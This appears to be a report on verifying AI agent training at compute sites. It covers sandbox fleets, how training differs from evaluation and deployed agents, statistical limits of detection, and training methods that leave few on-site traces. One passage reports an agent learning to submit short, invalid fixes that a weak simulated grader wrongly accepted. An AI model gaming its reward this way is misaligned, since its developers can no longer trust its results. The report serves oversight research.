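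The sandboxes ran while one model was working, and two other models were trained later, one on 16 GPUs for 65 hours and the other on 32 GPUs for 60 hours. No data had to pass between the sandboxes and the learner during training. The chip detectors would probably flag both jobs as training, but not as agent training.

The data is also easy to move. Nebius reports that the smaller model processed 8.9 billion tokens in five passes over the data, which works out to about 55,000 tokens per trajectory. At four bytes per token, all the successful trajectories would fit in about 7 gigabytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose limiting links between groups of GPUs to 1 megabyte per second, and sending the trajectories at that speed would take about two hours. Nebius published the full set, so anyone can train on it without running a sandbox.

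Developers also train on trajectories from other companies' models. Nebius lists a public collection of 49,897 trajectories made with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Before reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect trained its model on recorded examples, including 38,400 it had generated with DeepSeek's R1 model in various training environments.

Stored trajectories of this kind look less like training records than trajectories from a reinforcement learning run do. Nebius describes its data as a sequence of messages with a label for how the attempt ended, and doesn't mention token probabilities or loss masks. A company could build a similar dataset from its service logs by marking which sessions succeeded. But the full training dataset exists before training begins, so inspectors could check it in advance, as they could with pretraining data, if they knew which dataset the developer planned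 to use.

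## Telling agent training from other uses of sandboxes

A monitor could mistake several other activities for agent training, including generating synthetic data, running agents for customers, evaluating a finished model and testing ordinary software. A large site may do all of them at once. While Nebius was generating synthetic data by collecting its 67,074 trajectories, for example, its sandboxes ran agents, commands and tests much as they would have in a training run, but no model's weights changed.

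The table compares these activities by features a monitor might use. Operators have published measurements for training and for deployed agents. Most entries for the other activities are inferences from how that work is done.

| Activity | Arrival pattern | Repeated tasks | Sandbox lifetime | Grading step | Link to GPU jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent training | Burst at the start, then steady replacement or a new burst per batch | Groups of attempts at each task | Minutes to hours | After every rollout | Generator and learner, with new weights coming back |
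| Evaluation | One burst per evaluation | Often several attempts at each task | Same as training | After every attempt | Generator only |
| Synthetic data generation | Burst or steady stream | Often several attempts at each task | Same as training | Usually | Generator only, though a learner may use the data later |
| Deployed agents | Follows users' requests | Occasional | Seconds to overnight, often with long pauses | Sometimes | GPUs that serve customers |
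| Automated software testing | Follows changes to the code | Same tests on changing code | As long as the tests take | The tests are the whole job | None |

### Deployed agents and their pauses

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one day of records from a deployed coding agent, covering 35,037 sessions. In the median session, the model and its tools were working only 20% of the time. The rest was spent waiting, often for a person to approve an action or send another instruction. Most pauses lasted between 1 and 10 minutes, some lasted overnight, and the service kept the sandbox throughout.

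Training sandboxes are also idle most of the time, but mainly because the model is generating text. A rollout has no person to wait for, so a sandbox that stays open for ten minutes while no model is working on its task probably belongs to a customer. The exception is a training run whose GPU job has stopped, in which case thousands of sandboxes should become idle together rather than one at a time. To distinguish waiting for a model from waiting for a person, a monitor would need to know when each session contacts the model, which sandbox records alone may not show.

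Processor use is much less helpful, because a rule that flagged idle sandboxes would flag agent services along with training runs. In *Held While Waiting*, Sreenivasa (2026) ran customer-service agents on Amazon's hosting platform for agents, with a program playing the customer. The agents waited a median of 2.7 seconds for each model reply and then computed for an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same long idle periods and short bursts in 100 deployed agent sandboxes at the Chinese company Ant Group over an eight-hour workday.

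Sandbox lifetime has the same problem. Sreenivasa's conversations lasted 33 seconds on average, but the platform kept each environment for another 15 minutes unless the customer's software closed it. An unclosed environment therefore lasted about 15.5 minutes, the same as the median microVM at DeepSeek, even though most of that time came from the platform's default timeout and DeepSeek's figure presumably depended more on how long its agents worked.

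The number of commands per session varies too widely to distinguish agent training from other uses of sandboxes. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 10 tool calls per session for a coding agent at Microsoft. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of developers' own coding sessions, found an average of more than nine user requests per session and about 11 tool calls per request, or roughly 100 tool calls per session. The Huawei training runs, at 47 to 83 turns per rollout, fall between these two.

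Some deployed agents don't have the long pauses either. GitHub's cloud agent starts a fresh sandbox for each request and works alone until it finishes. If the developer replies the next day, it starts another sandbox. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 of these sessions from public projects, with an average of 45.6 tool calls each. Individually, these sessions would be hard to distinguish from training rollouts.

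Sessions with GitHub's agent start differently from training runs. In nearly 80% of the sessions, a developer had mentioned the agent in a comment or review, typed a prompt or assigned it an issue. By September 2026 there were about 840 sessions a day, or one about every 100 seconds. These counts cover only public projects with at least ten stars, so GitHub's full service must be larger, but its requests would still come from many people acting independently.

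*RL in the Wild* (2025), which describes traces from seven reinforcement learning workloads, leaves out arrival times because samples in the same training step can be treated as arriving together. That holds for synchronous batches, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection, describes a fully asynchronous run that produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks, an average of about 41 a second. After the initial burst, such a run's steady load might suggest training, since people use agents less at night, though a service with customers on every continent would also have a fairly steady load.

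Creating sandboxes in advance, an option in Sandman, also makes the arrival pattern harder to see. Google's customer tutorial *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard* sets up a pool of ten running sandboxes, from which a training job can get one in under 200 milliseconds. With a large enough pool, a burst of rollouts would appear in the assignment records, but the creation records would show only the pool refilling.

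### How often the same task comes back

Reinforcement learning usually compares several attempts at the same task, so repeated tasks should be a good sign of agent training. Repetition was conspicuous in the Amazon training runs that Yan and colleagues studied, which used only 24 to 88 tasks each, with one image per task, and compared attempts in groups of eight. One set of 32 runs, each with 24 tasks, created 79,861 sandboxes for rollouts, or about 2,500 per run and 104 per task in each run. In this set, about 80% of requests for the same image came less than ten seconds apart.

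DeepSeek's images repeat far less, with medians of three sandboxes per container image and one per microVM image. Huang and colleagues give 90th percentiles of only 28 and 3. A monitor that flagged every image used to start at least eight sandboxes in one job would flag practically every image in the Amazon runs, but miss at least half of DeepSeek's container images and at least 90% of its microVM images. The images used in training may repeat more often than these figures suggest, but a monitor with the same records couldn't separate them from the images used in evaluation and environment building.

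Tasks also repeat outside training. Amazon's team evaluated one set of trained models on 112 tasks held out of training, with eight attempts per task, the same number as in its training groups. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined 20 of GitHub's agent-written code contributions in detail and found that developers often assign the same issue to the agent several times to explore different solutions. Chang and colleagues found that 27% of the distinct queries to a search service recurred, and that these accounted for 67.3% of all search calls.

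A more specific pattern would be the same task returning for hours or days, with many new attempts each time. A training run revisits its tasks as the model changes, while an evaluation of a finished model normally goes through its list once. But a training run with a large task collection may visit most tasks only a few times. Xiaomi, for example, trained a model on more than 100,000 coding tasks, according to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Repetition is therefore useful evidence of training at an operator like Amazon, but its absence is only weak evidence against training.

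### Tests that have nothing to do with training

Software teams commonly run a project's tests in a fresh container whenever someone changes the code, a practice called continuous integration. Amazon's grading sandboxes, which apply an agent's patch and run the tests, do nearly the same thing. These grading sandboxes outnumber the rollout sandboxes, so most sandboxes in an Amazon training run would each look like ordinary software testing.

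Grading sandboxes would look more unusual as a group. A software team tests successive versions of its project. In the Amazon runs with 24 tasks, each run created about 150 grading sandboxes per task, all for patches to the same fixed version of the project. A monitor could notice this from image identifiers and timing without reading the code. Reusing sandboxes would make the pattern harder to notice. Sandman can now clean a grading sandbox and use it up to eight times, which in one comparison reduced the number of sandboxes created per grading by 29%.

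GitHub runs its agents and its automated tests on the same service, GitHub Actions. Richards and colleagues found that 1.9% of agent sessions began because an automated workflow had failed. Someone monitoring only the host machines would see test jobs and agents starting one another, even though no training was taking place.

Companies also grade agents that are already in use. Modal's *Scaling reinforcement learning at Applied Compute* (2026) is a promotional account of a Modal customer that trains custom agents for other businesses. Applied Compute scores its training rollouts with tests, written rubrics or a language model acting as judge. It uses the same grading system to score the work of live agents across thousands of sessions at once. So a fleet that runs and grades many agent sessions may be serving customers rather than training agents.

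### Evaluation, the hardest case

Evaluation uses the same images, agent software, commands and grading as training, and differs only in that no learner updates the model. Many developers also manage both with the same software. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report on an agent that operates mobile phones, describes a single software layer that creates, schedules and cleans up environments for training rollouts, data collection and evaluation. A separate training layer determines what happens to the results.

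The operator can easily tell these activities apart because different programs request the sandboxes. In DeepSeek's counts of running sandboxes, the "users" are the training, evaluation and data-construction programs that call the platform. A verifier with these counts could calculate each activity's share, if the operator labels the programs honestly.

Without the labels, a verifier would have to rely on clues such as duration and size, which would not reliably separate training from other uses. The Beam run lasted four weeks, whereas an evaluation ends when its tasks are done, but a developer may evaluate one model after another for weeks. Amazon's evaluation of 112 tasks needed only 896 rollouts per model, far fewer than its training runs, but the Huawei team's check of task difficulty involved about 87,000 attempts, more than the training runs that followed.

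Developers evaluate a model periodically while they train it, so a verifier who mistook these evaluations for training would still be right that training takes place at the site. It would be a more serious mistake to accuse an organization of training when it only tests finished models, such as an independent evaluator or a company choosing among products. Its sandboxes could show every feature in the table except the learner and the new weights.

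Synthetic data generation is even harder to classify, because a developer can train on the saved trajectories months later. A verifier who looked for a learner while the sandboxes were running would correctly find none.

### How many alarms would be right

Suppose that 5% of large sandbox fleets are training agents, and that a test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Among 10,000 fleets, 500 are training agents, and the test flags 450 of these. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 that aren't. Only about 49% of the 925 flags are correct.

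In general,

share of flags that are correct = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of fleets that are training agents, d is the share of those fleets that the test catches, and f is the share of other fleets that it wrongly flags. The next table keeps d at 90%.

| Fleets that are training agents | Correct flags if f = 5% | Correct flags if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 83% |
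| 20% | 82% | 96% |
| 80% | 99% | over 99% |

All of these inputs are assumptions. Nobody seems to have counted the world's large fleets by purpose or measured the error rates of a sandbox test. The bottom row might describe the leading AI developers. Most of them are already known to train agents, so a flag would almost always be right, but the verifier would learn little from it. The test would be most useful at sites that nobody suspected, where false alarms are most common.

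The test would be better at ruling out agent training than at confirming it. In the first example, 50 of the 9,075 unflagged fleets train agents, so a fleet without a flag has about a 0.6% chance of training agents, compared with 5% for all fleets. This assumes that operators don't adapt to the test.

Repeating the test might not improve it much, because the errors probably wouldn't be independent. If most false alarms come from sites that run large evaluations, those sites would still look like training sites the next day. A second test has to measure something that training has and evaluation lacks. If it had the same accuracy as the first and its errors were independent, it would flag 405 of the 450 correctly flagged fleets again and about 24 of the 475 others, and 94% of the remaining flags would be correct.

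### Connecting sandboxes to a learner

GPU monitoring could supply that second test. Existing classifiers are accurate on ordinary training, but their developers haven't tested them on reinforcement learning. They might detect a learner but couldn't show whether it was using trajectories from sandboxes. Rahman and Tajdari present their classifier as support for only one of the six verification layers in an earlier proposal.

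A verifier who finds both kinds of activity at one site still needs evidence that they belong to the same run. The Beam run, for example, used up to 1,920 GPUs for the learner and 8,576 for the generator, with the sandboxes running separately. The operator of a similar site could deny training an agent and say that the first group of GPUs was fine-tuning a chatbot, the second was serving customers, and the sandboxes were evaluating an earlier model.

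Timing could provide evidence of agent training at a site like DeepSeek's, where the training software pauses a GPU job's sandboxes whenever the scheduler interrupts the job. Suppose a site interrupts ten GPU jobs a day and a verifier counts a mass pause as a match if it falls within ten seconds before or after an interruption. The matching windows cover at most 200 of the day's 86,400 seconds, so an unrelated pause would match about 0.23% of the time. Three unrelated pauses would all match only about once in 80 million cases. These numbers are only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that unrelated pauses occur independently of interruptions. A site-wide fault that stopped everything at once would violate that assumption, and the resulting match would not be evidence of training.

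Even a perfect match shows only that the sandboxes depend on a GPU job. An operator could pause an interrupted evaluation in the same way, so the verifier would also need the chip readings from just before the interruption. If they showed gradient computation in the interrupted job, the operator would struggle to explain why a fine-tuning run had thousands of sandboxes waiting for it.

A learner's waiting times also provide evidence, and they don't depend on interruptions. Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 learner steps and identified the rollout whose completion ended each wait. Running the tests accounted for 8% to 11% of the learner's step time when each rollout went through one set of tests, and 38% when it went through two. So at Amazon, a slow test in a CPU sandbox can measurably delay the next computation on the learner's GPUs.

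Amazon's team used its own detailed logs. A verifier who had only the finishing times of grading sandboxes and the power draw of the learner's GPUs could look for a weaker version of the same pattern. Graders finish constantly in a large run, so a single match in timing would mean little, but a relationship that held over hundreds of learner steps would be hard to explain unless the two were connected. Evaluation shouldn't produce such a relationship, because no learner is waiting for its results.

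Failures in the sandbox system would be even more revealing. In one group of Amazon runs, 99.5% of failures to obtain a sandbox occurred because the service that checks new sandbox requests was unreachable. If a site's learner repeatedly ran out of work during such outages and resumed afterwards, the verifier would have good evidence that the learner depended on the sandboxes. A verifier could also test for this dependence by asking a cooperating operator to halt sandbox creation briefly. The halt would have to last long enough for the learner to use up any stock of finished rollouts.

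All of this requires the learner to be recognizable. Ansari warns that the boundary between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, because developers are getting more ability out of inference and small adaptations of existing models. The learner is the one part of the system that separates training from evaluation, and it will be easier to miss if its share of the work shrinks.

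### Coding tools and general agents

A verifier may also correctly identify agent training but misjudge what kind of system the developer is building. Aguirre's proposal, for example, would treat a narrow tool more leniently than a highly autonomous general system, but developers train both in sandboxes. Modal says the company that trains custom agents built one that turns photographed menus into online storefronts for the delivery service DoorDash. Another finds bugs within seconds of a programmer saving a change. Such training can involve thousands of sandboxes in parallel, some running for one to three hours.

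The number of sandboxes reveals little about a model's range, but the variety of environments might reveal more. Amazon's 122 runs trained models only on repairing software. DeepSeek's platform also supports security exercises, desktop tasks, Android tasks and games. An observer could infer some of this variety from the host machines, without reading the tasks. DeepSeek uses containers for most software work, microVMs for security tasks, and full virtual machines for Android. Game-playing agents with a time limit for each move can get priority on the processors.

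Developers of general agents have good reasons to use many environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that adding tasks within a single environment improves performance there, but that an agent has to practice under many different sets of rules to learn to adapt to new ones. *Agent-World* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Increasing the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978 raised the average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4% to 38.5%, with the largest gains between 10 and 500 environments.

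More environments can also mean more training data, which makes it hard to know what caused an improvement. To separate the two, *CompoWorld* (2026) compared two models that each trained on 1,000 examples from the same number of environments. One model's examples came from single environments and the other's from combinations of environments. The first scored 12.8 on a test of workplace automation, and the second scored 33.3. On two other tests, the model with single-environment training did slightly worse than the model before training. A developer who wants a general agent thus has a practical reason to build a varied fleet, which is work that a maker of a coding tool could skip.

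The evidence against treating a variety of tasks as a sign of generality is at least as good. According to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, large-scale training on coding tasks also improved the model's performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. A monitor watching that training would have seen software work and could have missed the broader gains.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) suggests why. It describes training the coding model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-written tasks and testing it on six outside benchmarks. The trained model finished with less work, and on one benchmark its median number of steps fell from 150 to 98. After comparing attempts at the same tasks before and after training, the paper concludes that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" and that it already had most of the specialized knowledge before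 training. The training and tests covered only coding, so this isn't evidence of transfer to other fields. But the ability to finish long tasks is close to what people mean by autonomy, and one would expect it to carry over.

A developer can also train a general agent in one kind of environment. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) proposes giving the model a computer sandbox and a broad mix of ordinary tasks, without specialized agent data. The sandbox images could then be nearly identical across the fleet, because the tasks differ in their prompts, which don't appear in sandbox records.

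A fleet of sandboxes with dozens of simulated business applications would look diverse, but it might exist to train one agent for one company's customer-service desk. Modal describes environments that imitate Salesforce, Slack and a company's internal systems so closely that the agent can't distinguish them from the real services. A varied fleet may also be running evaluations rather than training.

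Sandbox records also describe only what a training run added to the model. The Amazon runs, with as few as 24 tasks, began with a general-purpose language model that could already write, answer questions and use tools. A verifier who sees a varied fleet therefore has reasonable grounds to ask to test the resulting model, and shouldn't accept a fleet full of coding tasks as proof that the developer is making a narrow tool.

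## Agent training that runs few or no sandboxes

A verifier may also inspect a large GPU site and find no sandbox fleet, or one that looks too small for agent training. Agent training needs something to respond to the model's actions, but it doesn't have to be a container on a separate CPU server. Developers can run the model's code on less hardware, predict its results without running it, or pay another company to run it. They do so to save money or time, or to train on tasks that real software can't easily provide, and the weaker traces at the GPU site are a side effect.

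### Lighter and shared environments

A model that practices programming-contest problems writes a program without having to explore a project, and the grader runs the program on test inputs. For short tasks like this, DeepSeek's platform has a service called FnCall, which keeps a small set of containers running and gives them one program after another. This avoids creating a sandbox for every program, though Huang and colleagues don't report how much time it saves. FnCall has the weakest isolation of DeepSeek's options and keeps nothing from one program to the next, so software-engineering tasks still get their own sandboxes.

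If a site trained a model only on such problems, a verifier would find a few long-lived containers that are busy during training. There would be no bursts of sandbox creation or thousands of idle sandboxes holding memory. The GPU servers would still send programs to the containers, probably in large batches. Some programs would run on GPUs, because FnCall also has GPU containers for GPU code.

Software-engineering tasks can also run without containers. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave each rollout a private directory and used standard Linux features to block access to everything outside it. Most Python projects need only a set of libraries, typically about 100 megabytes, not a whole operating system image. The stored environments for 50,000 tasks therefore took up 13.5 gigabytes instead of 295, and setting one up took about 24 seconds instead of 90.

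The training run fit on one server with eight GPUs. Each update used 128 environments (8 attempts at each of 16 tasks), which ran on at most 32 of the server's 184 processor cores. The container version needed a second machine. On SWE-bench Verified, models trained without containers scored within 0.6 percentage points of those trained with them, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. But these were small models that solved fewer than 17% of the tasks. The method also restricted the choice of training tasks, and Yuan and colleagues kept only the 20,000 or so of the 50,000 that worked after a default installation.

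This design leaves no orchestrator records, container images or command traffic to separate CPU servers. The processor load is still there, but it is inside the GPU servers. GPU readings don't include it, though a meter on the whole server might detect it. Larger operators could probably do the same. At Amazon's average of three or four rollouts per GPU, an eight-GPU server would run about 30 rollouts at once, which would reserve about 60 virtual processors. Using separate CPU servers is therefore partly a choice, though DeepSeek also does it for security.

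Agents that operate websites and desktop programs need heavier environments, because each rollout normally gets its own running copy of the application. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) instead lets rollouts share one running copy and stores each rollout's changes separately, including changes to database entries, files and login sessions. For example, two agents practicing on the same online shop would share server software but have separate shopping carts.

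On a benchmark of visual web tasks, sharing made rollouts 6.2 times faster overall. It cut memory per environment from 1,745 to 190 megabytes and cut added storage from about 6,500 megabytes to 13. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way had final scores within 0.6 points of those it reached with ordinary containers on three benchmarks. The efficiency tests ran only eight environments at a time, so it is unclear how far the savings extend to a large fleet. The method also depends on identifying everything a rollout can change, since anything missed could let one agent's actions affect another's.

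The real software still runs here, so it still uses processor time. But a verifier who counted containers would underestimate the number of rollouts, because many rollouts share the same processes. A paused environment can exist as saved data with no process running. The operator's records could still give the right count, because the system numbers each environment.

### Predicted test results

Most of the sandboxes in Amazon's training runs existed only to run tests. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, trained a language model to judge a bug fix without running any. Their verifier starts from the bug report, the agent's fix and a known correct fix. It writes two to four questions, such as whether the change could break other parts of the project, and searches the code for answers. Then it gives a verdict of 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). The reward is

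r = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b),

where a and b are the raw scores that the model assigns to the verdicts 1 and 0. The reward is close to 1 when the model is confident that the fix works and close to 0 when it is confident that it doesn't.

When given one correct and one incorrect attempt on Python projects, the verifier rated the correct one higher about 81% of the time. To test whether this accuracy was good enough for training, Zeng and colleagues continued training a 9-billion-parameter model in two ways. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on three versions of SWE-bench.

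| | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| After training with real tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |
| After training with predicted rewards | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |

The final scores are close, but reinforcement learning added little with either kind of reward. Predicted rewards produced about three quarters of the improvement that real tests did on Verified and two thirds on Multilingual. On Pro, neither method changed the score by more than half a point.

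Predicted rewards eliminate the grading sandboxes and the test phase. They also make it practical to drop the separate image for each project. In this experiment, every rollout started from the same minimal Linux image, so a verifier could no longer use repeated images to find repeated tasks. The agents still ran real commands in sandboxes, so the long idle periods and the command traffic would remain. Judging a fix took about 180 seconds of model time, compared with 2,308 seconds for the average rollout.

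Working without a project's libraries also makes the tasks harder. Four leading models' solve rates were an average of 7.1 percentage points lower in the minimal image. The method still depends on some test runs, because Zeng and colleagues trained the verifier on fixes that real tests had already labeled, covering about 3,700 issues.

### Simulated commands, tools and websites

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaced the tests and also the programs that an agent runs while it works. If an agent were fixing the calendar program that crashes on 29 February, a lightweight sandbox would open and edit the files, and a language model would write what the program would have printed. Sun and colleagues kept the file operations real because they take little compute and because an invented file could badly mislead the agent.

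An agent that solved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified with real execution solved only 60.2% with the best simulator. A second model predicted the final test results and was right 77% of the time. When Sun and colleagues used a version that predicted results without reasoning first, the agent learned to submit short, invalid fixes that the model wrongly accepted. But simulated data worked about as well as real data for imitation learning. A model trained on 5,700 simulated trajectories solved 52.2% of the tasks, compared with 51.4% for one trained on the same number from real containers.

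A site that trained this way would run fewer sandboxes, and those would only store and edit files, using very little processor time. The simulators would run on GPUs, and a chip monitor would probably label their work as inference.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a single model that can completely replace the sandbox. It imitates seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones. The prompt describes a starting state, such as a Linux machine with particular software installed, and the model writes the environment's response to each of the agent's actions. For search tasks, the team had the model invent worlds, such as a version of 2030 in which 430 people have moved to Mars, so the agent couldn't answer from memory and had to search.

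An agent trained in these invented worlds scored 50.3% on a test of collecting facts from the real web, compared with 45.6% for one trained with a live search engine. The simulator left full answers out of its search summaries, so the agent learned to open the pages. For other tools, the results depended on the simulator's instructions. On a test of 32 software applications, the agent's score started at 32.4. It fell to 31.5 after training with general instructions and rose to 36.1 with detailed ones that specified errors and incomplete results to include. Two earlier systems also use a model to simulate tools. *GTM* (2025) imitates the responses of many tools instead of calling them, and *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) works without access to the real environment.

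Full simulation uses no sandboxes, images or requests to outside websites. A verifier would find one group of GPUs running the agent, another running the simulator, and text passing between them, along with a learner and its weight updates. This setup probably doesn't save money, at least for software tasks, because a simulator needs GPU time for every response, while Amazon's sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as its GPUs. The Qwen team says the purpose of its simulator is to create situations that real environments rarely produce, not to cut costs.

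The Qwen team also used real execution to build the simulator, training it on more than 10 million recorded interactions, many of them from the team's own containers and virtual machines. A developer who used someone else's simulator would not need to run those machines.

Yan, Jiao and colleagues object that simulation leaves out hidden state and real side effects, so they expect high-quality training to keep depending on real software. Their own system makes real software cheaper to use, which gives them an interest in the question. But a 2026 survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, raises a similar concern that agents can overfit to simplified environments and learn behavior that fails in real ones.

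Measurements of simulators support part of this objection. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models the complete state of a software environment, an action, and the code that carries out the action. The models predicted the resulting state correctly at least 99% of the time when the action changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something, and at most 12% of the time when it made five or more changes.

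The agent would not see many of these errors. For example, when it buys shares in a simulated investment account, the simulator may correctly reply that the order went through but fail to update the holdings, the cash balance and the transaction log. When an action required three or more changes and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time. Liu and colleagues tested the models without extended reasoning, and newer models probably do better.

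On this evidence, simulation is more likely to replace sandboxes for search agents than for coding agents. A search engine returns text and queries don't change it, so a simulator can imitate it well enough to train on. A software project changes with every edit, and if the simulator gets the project's state wrong, training can reward a failed fix.

### Simulators that run on GPUs

Agents that play games or control robots can also practice in environments that run on the GPUs themselves. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) report in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* that running the environment typically takes 50% to 90% of the time in conventional reinforcement learning. They had coding agents rewrite five environments to run faster, four of them on a GPU. The rewrite sped up a Pokémon battle simulator from 681 steps per second during training to about 15 million. With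 a model of 200 million parameters, the rewritten single-player environments took up at most 4% of training time.

The speedup didn't reduce accuracy. Karten and colleagues trained models in the original and rewritten versions and tested each model in both. All five pairs were equivalent within preset margins, and the Pokémon win rates were identical.

Robotics had already moved in this direction. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) reports that training that once took days or weeks on thousands of CPU cores now takes hours on one GPU. Observations, actions and rewards stay on the GPU throughout. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) uses GPU simulators to train models that combine vision, language and physical action.

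In these cases, the CPU fleet and its network traffic disappear. The simulator adds GPU work, which a classifier might misclassify as scientific computing. The model and the simulator also have to wait for each other, so power use might alternate between them, though nobody seems to have measured this for detection.

GPU simulators are a poor fit for ordinary software. Karten and colleagues say the approach works best when the same action always has the same result and the state has a fixed size, and that network calls and other external dependencies may need extra engineering. A typical coding task involves package managers, test suites and files of any length. GPU simulators therefore matter more for monitoring game-playing and robot agents than for monitoring coding agents.

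### Sandboxes on other companies' machines

A developer can also keep ordinary sandboxes but run them elsewhere. The Huawei framework that Du and colleagues describe can run the same sandboxes on a local Docker installation, a Kubernetes cluster or a cloud container service. Several companies sell sandboxes as a service. One of them, Daytona, compared single containers, hosted sandboxes, Kubernetes containers and cloud virtual machines in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026).

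The time until a sandbox could run its first command varied by a factor of up to 110, with hosted sandboxes the fastest. On a realistic coding task, the gap between hosted sandboxes and virtual machines shrank to a factor of 1.9. Over 150 actions, the fastest option took 23.4 seconds and the slowest 42.5, not counting the model's own time.

Graviet and colleagues emphasize that the 19-second difference adds up to 5,316 hours over a million rollouts. But those hours would cost around $530 at about 10 cents an hour, the list price of one of Amazon's standard sandboxes. The difference is also only about 2% of the average 920-second attempt in the Huawei runs. Unless slow sandboxes leave expensive GPUs waiting, a developer can choose its sandbox provider for convenience. Renting also isn't a large expense, since Amazon's low estimate of sandbox costs already used public rental prices.

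If a developer rents all its sandboxes, the GPU site no longer has the host machines, images and processor load. Commands and results still cross the site's outside connection. At 1 megabyte per sandbox, a rented fleet as large as one DSec unit would exchange about 3 gigabits per second with the site at its peak. That would be noticeable on a connection with little other traffic, but not on one that also serves millions of customers. The provider would still have records of the sandboxes being created, and the developer would have the bills. A developer that cuts off its training from the internet, as OpenAI now does, would need a private connection to the provider or its own sandboxes.

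DeepSeek rents cloud machines only for peak demand, which weakens the on-site evidence much less. Only container tasks whose images have already been copied to the cloud can move there, so microVMs and tasks with rarer images stay in DeepSeek's own data center. A verifier at the site would still find a fleet, but with lower peaks in usage.

### How much a missing fleet proves

The value of a missing fleet as evidence depends on how much agent training happens without one. Let p be the share of large GPU sites that train agents, m the share of those that have no fleet on site, and s the share of other sites that run a fleet for some other purpose. Then

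share of sites without a fleet that train agents = (p × m) ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − s)).

Suppose that half of all large GPU sites train agents, and that 30% of the sites that don't train agents have sandbox fleets. If only 5% of agent-training sites lack a fleet, the absence of one lowers the chance of agent training from 50% to about 7%. If 20% lack one, the chance falls to 22%, and if half lack one, it falls only to 42%. All of these inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured the share of agent-training sites that lack a fleet.

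For large-scale training of coding agents, m is probably low today. DeepSeek, Amazon, Tencent and Moonshot all run large numbers of sandboxes, although companies that don't would have less reason to publish papers about them. Most experiments with the alternatives used models with 3 to 35 billion parameters. The Qwen team also trained a 397-billion-parameter agent on simulated searches, but its score rose by only 3.9 points, compared with 16.3 for the smaller model. For agents that search the web, play games, control robots or solve short programming problems, the absence of a sandbox fleet is much weaker evidence against training.

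Before concluding that a site has no sandbox fleet, the verifier would need to check not only the CPU racks but also the CPUs inside the GPU servers and the site's connections to outside sandbox providers. Even if these checks found nothing, the developer could be training agents on simulated environments or stored trajectories.

The simulators and the test-free verifier were all trained on data from real code execution, often run by the same team. A developer that had run no sandboxes anywhere for a year, including on rented machines, would have had to get its simulator or its trajectories from someone else. That would be fairly good evidence that the developer had not trained a coding agent from scratch, but an empty CPU room at one site on one day would be very little evidence.

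## Who could observe the sandboxes, and how far the records can be trusted

A verifier who finds a large sandbox fleet or an empty CPU room needs records to explain it, and the operator keeps nearly all of them. A cloud provider, a company that hosts sandboxes, an outside assessor working inside an AI lab, and an inspector sent under an international agreement might also have access to some. The entries in this table are inferences from how the platforms work.

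| Observer | Records within reach | Usually out of reach | What the operator controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Machines rented, hours billed, traffic totals, storage volumes | Programs inside the rented machines, GPUs elsewhere | Which services it uses, how it splits work among accounts and providers |
| Hosted sandbox company | Creations and deletions, images, durations, commands, bills | The learner and the model's weights | How many providers it uses, where grading runs |
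| Assessor inside a lab | Orchestrator records, GPU job schedules, storage listings, conversations with staff | Systems outside the agreed access | The scope of access, how long logs last |
| International inspector | Declared logs, the machines and cables themselves, readings from the inspector's own meters | Undeclared sites | The declaration, and the software on every machine |

How much a cloud provider can observe depends on what the customer rents. If the customer uses the provider's container service, the provider handles each request for a sandbox and could count them. If the customer rents whole machines and installs its own orchestrator, the provider can see only the machines' bills, traffic and processor load. A customer can also turn on Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that protects a running program's data from the machine's owner. *Verifying International Agreements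 on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this feature for inspections, but notes that it is more commonly used to hide customers' work from cloud providers.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, describes what the main vendors log. Amazon's audit logs link requests to a customer's identity. Google always records administrative actions, but customers have to turn on logging of data access. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content left out. These logs cover requests to the vendors' models, and sandbox logs may follow other rules. If sandbox logs also lasted 30 days, an investigation that began five weeks after a training run ended would find no sandbox logs from the run.

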